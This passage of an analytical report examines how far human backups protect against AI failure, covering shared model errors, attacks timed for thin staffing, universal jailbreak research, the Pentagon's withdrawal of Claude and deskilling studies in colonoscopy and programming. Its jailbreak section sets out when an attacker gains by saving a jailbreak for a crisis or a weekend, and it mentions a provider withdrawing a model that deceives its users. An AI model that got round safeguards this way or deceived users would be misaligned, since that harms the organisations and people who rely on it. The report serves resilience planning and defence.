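Goel and colleagues modified error consistency in two ways to create Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. If one model gives answer A 80% and answer B 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. CAPA averages this over all questions, then adjusts for chance in the same way as error consistency. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

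Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions.

Both studies used ordinary test questions, so they do not show what happens when inputs differ from the training data. Even a hard question can resemble that data. The weather models provide more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to err on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

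### Using a second AI as the backup

A second AI model can still be a good backup in an outage, when any working model is better than none. It is less useful against silent failure. If an organisation compared two models' answers and called in a person when they disagreed, it would miss any error that both models made. At the rate Kim and colleagues measured, that would be 60% of the cases in which both models are wrong.

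Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right three-quarters of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lawyer who could recognise the correct answer would have been a much better safeguard than the vote.

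A backup that works differently from the AI is more promising. For record-breaking weather, that could mean keeping a physics-based model alongside an AI model, even if the AI is better on average. But most AI weather models need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they start a forecast, so a fault in that estimate could spoil both forecasts.

### Do people fail on the same unfamiliar cases?

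People also learn from past cases, so a shift in conditions can make a task harder for them while also causing AI errors. No doctor had treated COVID-19 before the pandemic, for example. If the same cases are hard for both, the covariance in the difficulty model is positive and the human backup is less useful than it seems. People can respond in some ways that a fixed model can't, such as by phoning a colleague in a city where the disease arrived earlier.

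Researchers first designed error consistency to compare people with image-classification software. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and others that found an early trend toward more human-like mistakes in models trained on more data. If that trend has continued, people and AI may now share more blind spots. But similar mistakes on images don't establish how doctors' or forecasters' mistakes would compare with AI's in a crisis.

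Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, was a difficult storm whose track shifted well to the east over the last three days. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall than the official forecast, but its predictions jumped around, while the human forecasters moved theirs steadily eastward. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

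The hurricane center's forecasters see the AI forecasts and blend them with others, so their results do not show how accurate they would be if the AI failed. In an outage, they would still have the physics-based models. Going by Google DeepMind's figures, they might lose about a day's worth of accuracy, which is serious but much less so than having no forecast.

A silent failure would be harder to handle, but the forecasters have information that the AI model does not use. The center's operations chief told AFP that specialists look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. This data could help them notice when a storm is stronger than the model implies. A radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI reader has no such advantage unless they know something about the patient that the scan does not show.

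## Jailbreaks, timed attacks and emergency withdrawal of a model

Criminals can time an attack for a public holiday, when fewer staff may be available to take over, whereas a sudden equipment fault is no more likely then than on any other day. People also cause AI failures for good reasons. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its provider or a government may switch it off for everyone, including organisations that badly need it that day.

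Models that treat failures as random describe such failures poorly. The joint-failure formula still holds, but past failure rates are a bad guide to its inputs, because an attacker can look for the hours when the human backup is weakest. Suppose a bank's staff catch 95% of the frauds that get past its AI tool during a 40-hour working week, 70% at most other times, and only 20% during a two-hour gap between shifts on Sunday night. They would catch about 75% of these frauds if the frauds came at random times, but only 20% if a gang that knew the rota struck during the gap. Raising the catch rate in the gap to 70% would add less than one percentage point to the average but 50 points to the rate against the gang.

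### When attackers strike

Much of the evidence on timing concerns ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. The security company Sophos (2026) analysed 661 incidents of various kinds that its staff handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours.

That figure partly reflects how much of the week falls outside business hours. With a 40-hour business week, 76% of attacks would come outside business hours if they were spread evenly through the week. On that basis, the hourly rate of attacks was about 2.3 times as high outside business hours as during them, or about three times as high with a 50-hour business week.

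Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) gives a similar result from a survey the company ran with the research firm Censuswide. The survey covered 1,500 security and IT leaders in ten countries, according to Asser's *Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Organizations Spike During Holidays, Weekends* (2025). Of the attacks they reported, 52% came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and ten public holidays make up about 31% of the year, so an attack was about 2.4 times as likely on one of those days as on a working day. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, for example, began on a Sunday, according to BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays*.

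Sophos and Semperis both sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But their findings agree closely even though one used incident records and the other used people's recollections, which makes the findings more credible.

Semperis also found that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a stock market listing, a round of layoffs or a similar upheaval. This is harder to interpret without knowing how many companies go through such events anyway. Of the attacks that followed an upheaval, 42% followed a listing, or about a quarter of all attacks. That share looks oddly high because few companies list their shares in any given year. Some respondents may have counted events from long before the attack.

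Thin staffing explains night and weekend attacks better than attackers' time zones, which could account only for the nights. Among organisations with a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, 78% cut its staff by at least half at weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. Attackers also often have some choice of day. In Sophos's data, they typically reached the server that controls logins within 3.4 hours of breaking in, while the median intrusion lasted three days. They may have spent some of that time stealing data rather than waiting.

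The ransomware figures are good evidence that attackers favour times when few people are available to respond, such as a quiet Sunday, but not that they wait for crises like storms or epidemics. An attacker can also weaken the human backup directly. The people who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 did this by jamming telephone lines.

### One jailbreak, many users

A provider usually gives all its customers the same model with much the same safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on a bank's chatbot may also work on a pharmacy's. Once the technique spreads online, staff at many organisations may have to deal with it on the same day. It sometimes works on other providers' models too, because providers train on similar text and build similar safeguards.

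The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many types of harmful request. "Universal" here refers to the range of topics, not users. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find in some cases. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts took about 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer one for biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The UK government called this a huge stride but acknowledged that protection still varies between companies.

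Protection also varies between topics. Davies gave a time of five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The biological figures may overstate how well a pharmacy's assistant would resist a customer who wants a second opioid prescription. A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model is safer, because differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in Davies's data.

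More recent tests found large differences between companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either of those two below an estimated $14,000. These results suggest that the weakness is more serious in some models than in others, though a model that withstood these attacks may still have a universal jailbreak.

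When a provider fixes a model it hosts, every customer gets the fix, but an organisation that runs a model on its own machines has to install the fix itself. Davies also found models with downloadable weights 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A hospital that keeps such a model for outages may therefore be giving attackers an easier target.

### Would anyone save a jailbreak for a crisis?

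AISI and FAR.AI measured how hard safeguards are to break but did not study when real attackers choose to break them. Their results include no jailbreak timed to a crisis, so the worry about such attacks is based mainly on the comparison with ransomware.

The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker who holds back a jailbreak may lose it. Suppose the provider finds and fixes a jailbreak after 30 days on average, and a suitable crisis comes about once a year, both at random. The chance that the crisis comes first is 30 / (30 + 365), or about 8%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the jailbreak would be at least 13 times as valuable to the attacker in the crisis. Waiting five days for a weekend is much less risky, because the jailbreak would have an 85% chance of still working. Predictable quiet periods may therefore be a bigger problem than disasters.

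An attacker who can find a new jailbreak within hours doesn't need to save one in advance and can start looking once the crisis has begun. Stronger safeguards help because if the search takes weeks, most storms will be over before the attacker finds one.

An attacker's goal also affects whether a crisis is a good time to attack. A crisis is more attractive to someone who wants to disrupt a service or steal money while staff are busy than to someone who wants instructions for a weapon, who can get them on any day.

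### Switching a model off for everyone

Most of the provider outages that Chu and colleagues studied ended within ten hours, but an emergency withdrawal could last for weeks or be permanent. A provider might withdraw a model after discovering that it deceives its users, that someone has tampered with it, or that criminals are using a jailbreak the provider cannot fix. The crisis then makes the AI unavailable, and every organisation that depends on it needs its human backup on the same day.

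Backup plans that would each work alone can fail when many organisations lose the same model at once. Suppose 100 organisations use one model, and each would need 20 extra people for five days while it set up an alternative. A staffing agency with 200 contractors could easily supply one of them. If all 100 lose the model together, they need 2,000 people, and the agency can send each of them only two. A drill at a single organisation would not reveal this shortage.

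Attackers could also provoke a withdrawal deliberately. Someone who publishes a serious enough jailbreak on a busy day might get the provider to switch the model off, which would disrupt organisations that the attacker could never have broken into.

### How dependence makes withdrawal harder

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can turn off a dangerous AI only if they spot the danger in time, can reach the systems involved, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence threatens the last condition, because an organisation that has no other way to do the work can be unable to switch off its AI in practice, even if it has the legal right to do so.

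A simple calculation shows the role of the human backup. Let H be the harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and L the loss if nobody did the model's work after it was switched off. People reduce that loss to (1 − coverage) × L. If switching off would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds:

(1 − coverage) × L / H

Suppose that H is 1,000 and L is 200, in any unit of harm.

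| Coverage by the human backup | Cost of switching off | Probability of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1% |
| 75% | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 100 | 10% |
| 0% | 200 | 20% |

With a good backup, a 1% suspicion that the model is dangerous is enough to justify withdrawing it. If the backup's coverage falls to 50%, the authorities should wait until the suspicion reaches 10%. Giving the AI twice as much work would double every figure in the last column. A weak backup does harm even if the model never fails, because it makes people slower to stop a model that might be dangerous.

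Dependence on a model also weakens the threat to switch it off. A regulator may tell a provider to repair its model or shut it down, but if a shutdown would leave hospitals unable to function, the provider can reasonably suspect a bluff. Customers have the same difficulty when they threaten to leave a supplier they can't replace.

Some reluctance to withdraw a model is sensible. If officials withdrew every model as soon as the probability of danger reached 1%, about 99 in 100 withdrawals would be false alarms, each causing real disruption. The argument is for keeping that disruption small. Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how much dependence has delayed withdrawals in practice.

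### The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude

The US government provided a real test of withdrawing a model in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, a senior official told reporters that cutting Anthropic off was possible but would need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

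On 27 February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had hardly any alternative ready for its classified work, since xAI, the maker of Grok, had become the second company approved for classified settings only that week (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

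The order came just before the war with Iran. The military reportedly kept using Claude in its operations there (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

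The deadline also slipped. Six months from the order would have been 27 August. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and that an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. According to CBS News, the work included removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

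Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had switched months before. Citing a BBC report of 5 October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) says that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and that the delay arose because so many systems used the model. The whole process had taken about seven months.

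The courts disagreed about whether the government could label Anthropic a risk. On 27 August, a judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, a group of former officials asked that court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). An organisation that completely changes how it works to follow such an order may find that a court later cancels the order.

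### What the case says about dependence

The seven months could be read as evidence that dependence makes a model hard to switch off. The government plainly needed Anthropic's help to remove the company's technology. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help.

But the dispute was about contract terms, not about a model that had started to cause harm. Nextgov noted that Hegseth did not explain why a supply-chain risk could stay in classified networks for six more months. The Pentagon may have depended on Claude too much to remove it at once, or officials may not have considered it dangerous enough to justify the disruption. If they had found that an enemy controlled the model, they might have switched it off within hours and accepted the consequences. The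 case therefore shows how long an orderly replacement can take, but not how the Pentagon would have coped with a sudden one.

Some users moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported within days that ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had pulled back from Claude for defence work and were replacing it. It is easier to start replacing a tool than to finish, but a small company with one coding assistant has less to change than a military with classified networks.

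Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have been "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the military lost little in the end, and the main drawback of depending on Claude was having to switch away from it.

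### Ways to make withdrawal cheaper

A provider can withdraw a model in stages, starting with the customers who can best do without it. In the example of the 100 organisations, the agency's 200 contractors could help ten organisations at a time. If each group needed them for five days, every organisation would get enough contractors, but the last group would keep using the model until day 45. That delay might be acceptable if the model is suspected of bias, but not if an attacker controls it.

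Exemptions create a similar problem. Under the March memo, Pentagon units could apply to keep Claude for critical work if they had "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). An exemption protects the most important work but leaves the suspect model where a failure would do the most damage. A provider could instead first remove the model's most dangerous permissions, such as sending payments, while people continue to use it for drafting and search.

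Returning to an older model is probably the quickest remedy when an update introduced the fault, because customers already know the older version and their software once worked with it. It won't help if both versions have the same flaw, if an attacker has broken into the provider's systems, or if a government has banned all of the provider's products, as in the Pentagon's case. An older model may also have weaker safeguards. Experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the older of AISI's two models and 7 hours for the newer. If the newer one had to be withdrawn and its users went back to a model like the older, finding a jailbreak might again take 10 minutes.

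Stand-by models from other makers avoid some of these problems, although different models often share errors. Customers have to approve and connect them in advance, which the Pentagon had barely begun to do for its classified work. The other makers also need spare capacity. If two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity and one closes, the other would need 140% of its capacity to serve everyone. With four such providers, the remaining three could serve everyone at 93% of capacity.

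A customer that loses one AI supplier over an ethical dispute could lose the next for the same reason. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, according to Michigan Public. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* recounts that OpenAI then accepted the Pentagon's terms but quickly added limits on surveillance after a backlash. This did not stop the replacement, and the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models by September.

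None of these arrangements preserves people's ability to do the work themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki list human expertise, alongside independent fallback systems and tested procedures, as a way to make switching off less disruptive. The Pentagon responded by buying more models. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Staff can follow such a rule with any supplier's model, but it gives them practice only in using AI, not in working without it.

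## What happens to human skill when AI does the work

People who use AI every day may do worse without it than they did before they had it. Writers often call any such drop deskilling, but it can happen in three ways that affect human backups differently.

### Lost skill, missing skill and reduced effort

Suppose three radiologists each miss 10 of every 100 fractures when they read scans without the AI reader's marks. The first missed only 5 before she spent years relying on the AI, so she has lost some of her skill. The second trained with AI from the start and has never missed fewer than 10, so he never acquired the skill his hospital assumes he has. The third misses 10 because she expects the AI to check the scans after her, and she misses only 5 when she knows it won't.

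The third radiologist, like Gan and Gan's reviewer who defers to the tool, is a good backup during an outage but a poor one when the tool fails silently. The other two are weak backups in both cases. The first may regain the skill with practice, but the second needs to learn it for the first time.

An experiment could distinguish between reduced effort, lost skill and skill that was never learned. Researchers would first test everyone's unaided ability, then randomly assign some people to work with AI for several months and the rest to work without it. They would then retest everyone unaided, after telling half of each group that the AI would check their answers and the other half that it would not. If the AI users did worse only when they expected a check, the cause would be reduced effort. If they did worse either way and scored lower than they had on the first test, they would have lost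 skill. Beginners who had failed to learn a skill would have improved less than beginners who worked without AI.

No study described below does all of this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes close in one respect. It tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse afterwards, but they chose to ask, so they may already have been struggling. Workplace data are even less informative. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show how people apply existing skills, and seldom show whether they are forming new ones.

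### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

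In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the change. It left out the first 100 after the change at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

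| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after the AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

However, the last row of the table shows that even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their own skill had dropped by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

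The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. Doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could strongly affect detection.

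Luck may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. A centre that does unusually well for three months will often do less well in the next three, whatever tools it uses. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never adopted AI, which would have shown how much rates were changing anyway.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would mostly mean they were making less effort, and three months does seem a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. But the doctors could see when the AI was off, so they were not simply relying on it to catch what they missed. They may instead have picked up a habit of searching less thoroughly. In another team's experiment,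 doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret its findings more favourably. They argue that doctors may give less attention to spotting adenomas and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This need not harm patients while the AI works. In an outage, though, doctors would have to spot adenomas without it, a skill they may have practised less.

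### Japanese and Norwegian doctors who kept their skill

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups were similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without AI. The others showed no significant change.

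The most obvious difference from Poland is the longer period. Doctors improve with experience over three years, and this could hide some harm from the AI. The Japanese centre had no doctors who worked entirely without AI, so nobody knows whether its doctors would have improved faster without it. The Polish doctors, with 28 years of experience, probably had less left to learn. The Japanese doctors may also have learned from the AI, which repeatedly showed them growths they might have overlooked.

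The patients may have differed as well. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues, in their *Reply to Henry and East*, put the numbers at 31 without AI and 16 with it. They answered that these cancers averaged about two centimetres, too large for the AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in a way the matching had missed. This defence of the AI is reasonable, but it makes the matching look less reliable.

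*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors used AI and then had it taken away. The 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The figures below are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
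|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, however, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

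Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their last examinations took place on average four to six months after those with AI. They may have regained any lost skill by then. If so, the Norwegian result is reassuring about withdrawing AI permanently, but less so about an afternoon's outage, which would give doctors no time to recover their skills.

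These studies don't settle whether AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems fair, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely.

### What the AI adds while it works

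The largest study of these tools in routine use, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared 42 randomly chosen hospitals and clinics for US veterans that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the devices added about 5 percentage points.

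In *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Mori, a senior member of the Polish study's team, told The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI with some patients and not with others, it may make their unaided work worse, which would make the AI look better by comparison. The veterans' study avoids this problem because the doctors in its comparison group had no AI at their sites. The doctors with AI still did better, though by less than the 8 points Zhou reports from 44 pooled trials.

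Without AI, detection rates in the comparison group fell by 0.7 points, far less than the 6 points in Poland. But an average over 97 sites fluctuates much less than an average over four, so this does not rule out that the Polish centres had a low quarter by chance.

The study did not test how doctors who had used AI performed after losing it, and Dominitz and colleagues describe the AI's effect on skill as undetermined. Even if the doctors' skill were intact, an outage would lower their adenoma detection by about 5 points. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on the devices too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

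### People who learn with AI from the start

According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), an editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees that hides gaps in their skill until it is taken away. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), the only direct comparison among these colonoscopy studies, suggests otherwise. It compared six newly trained doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned from the AI's frequent alerts to look carefully.

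Although there were 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one unusually talented or careless doctor could account for most of the gap. The result still shows that people can learn with AI and be able to work without it.

Experiments on programmers are less encouraging. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 mostly junior software engineers did exercises with an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the work immediately afterwards. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result went against its commercial interest.

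*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether such a gap lasts. It compared 29 students who wrote a program with AI to 26 who wrote one without it. The AI group's code earned a higher average grade, 0.89 against 0.69. But the AI group scored lower on a quiz about what they had just done, 0.41 against 0.53, and the gap was unchanged 48 hours later. Only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others.

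People remember less of a program they did not write, so not remembering it is weak evidence that they couldn't write one. It still matters for a human backup, because an engineer who has to repair software while the AI is down will be slower if nobody on the team knows how the code works.

Longer studies exist, but they are not randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students started using AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those who showed signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, except for programmers who had qualified for elite contests. How people use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it,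 although the elite programmers were probably unusual in other ways too.

### Worse results within 15 minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with a GPT-5 assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The assistant was then removed without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. The other group worked on all the same problems without AI. Anyone could skip a problem.

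The first two experiments used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and harder, multi-step ones. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table shows the share of the last three problems that people failed to solve. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

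| | People analysed | Failed, never had AI | Failed, after losing AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 26% | 43% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 23% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 11% | 24% | 0.42 |

The first experiment's exclusion rule was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, which removed many weak participants from the group without AI. Weak participants with AI could stay in by copying its answers. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, and the effect was less than half as large. The 6-point gap in that experiment is the more reliable estimate for fractions.

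People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill can't explain these results. Reduced effort explains part of them. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the other group, and that difference accounts for about half of the gap. They also gave more wrong answers, which may be due to missed practice, because the other group had just worked through a dozen similar problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake.

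In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They failed 35% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations failed 24%. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored about the same beforehand.

The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to try hard, unlike a radiologist with an injured patient. Liu and colleagues also tested people straight after removing the AI, so their study doesn't show whether the effect fades within hours or builds up with daily use.

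### Pilots and years of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. This fits Bainbridge's observation that operators who are out of practice overshoot when they take control.

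Pilots' experience with autopilots is a better guide to whether AI tools erode doctors' skills than to how much. Autopilots take over the continuous control of an aircraft, which relies on hand-eye coordination, while AI tools for colonoscopy and radiology take over noticing and judging, skills that may fade at a different rate. A doctor who uses AI for only some patients also gets far more unaided practice than a pilot who flies by hand for a few minutes per flight.

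### From detection rates to failure rates

To estimate what a human backup is worth, an organisation needs the share of cases in which people fail. The adenoma detection rate does not provide it, because many patients have no adenoma. If P is the share of patients who have one, the doctors' failure rate is:

1 − (detection rate / P)

Nobody knows P for the Polish patients, and the answer depends heavily on it.

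| Patients who have an adenoma | Failure rate before AI | Failure rate after AI | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 78% | 8% |
| 50% | 43% | 55% | 28% |
| 38% | 26% | 42% | 60% |
| 30% | 5% | 25% | 375% |

The 8% increase in the first row would be correct only if every patient had an adenoma, which is certainly false. The third row is more realistic. It uses an estimate, cited by Orzeszko and colleagues, that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. If the Polish doctors missed the same share of affected patients before they started using AI, 38% of patients had an adenoma. On these assumptions, coverage in an outage would have dropped from 74% to 58%.

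This figure is uncertain, partly because the 26% refers to adenomas while the detection rate counts patients. If a doctor finds only one of a patient's three adenomas, the patient still counts as a detection, so the share of patients missed is probably lower than 26%. The calculation also assumes that P stayed the same. If it had fallen from 38% to 30% when the centres took patients from their waiting lists, the doctors' failure rate would not have changed.

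The result also depends on which growths are counted. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, at nearly the same rate before the AI (0.062 per examination) and after it (0.063). But they found only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a drop of nearly half in their detection rate.

Finally, a failure rate measured across all patients is appropriate for an outage, but it would be too low for a silent failure if the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder for people.

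### Untested in a crisis

None of these studies tested people in a crisis. The doctors examined outpatients, and Liu's participants answered questions online for about three dollars. Deskilling might matter less in a crisis, because people who know that lives depend on them will try harder. But it might matter more, because they would have less time, face less familiar cases, and be unable to rely on well-practised routines.

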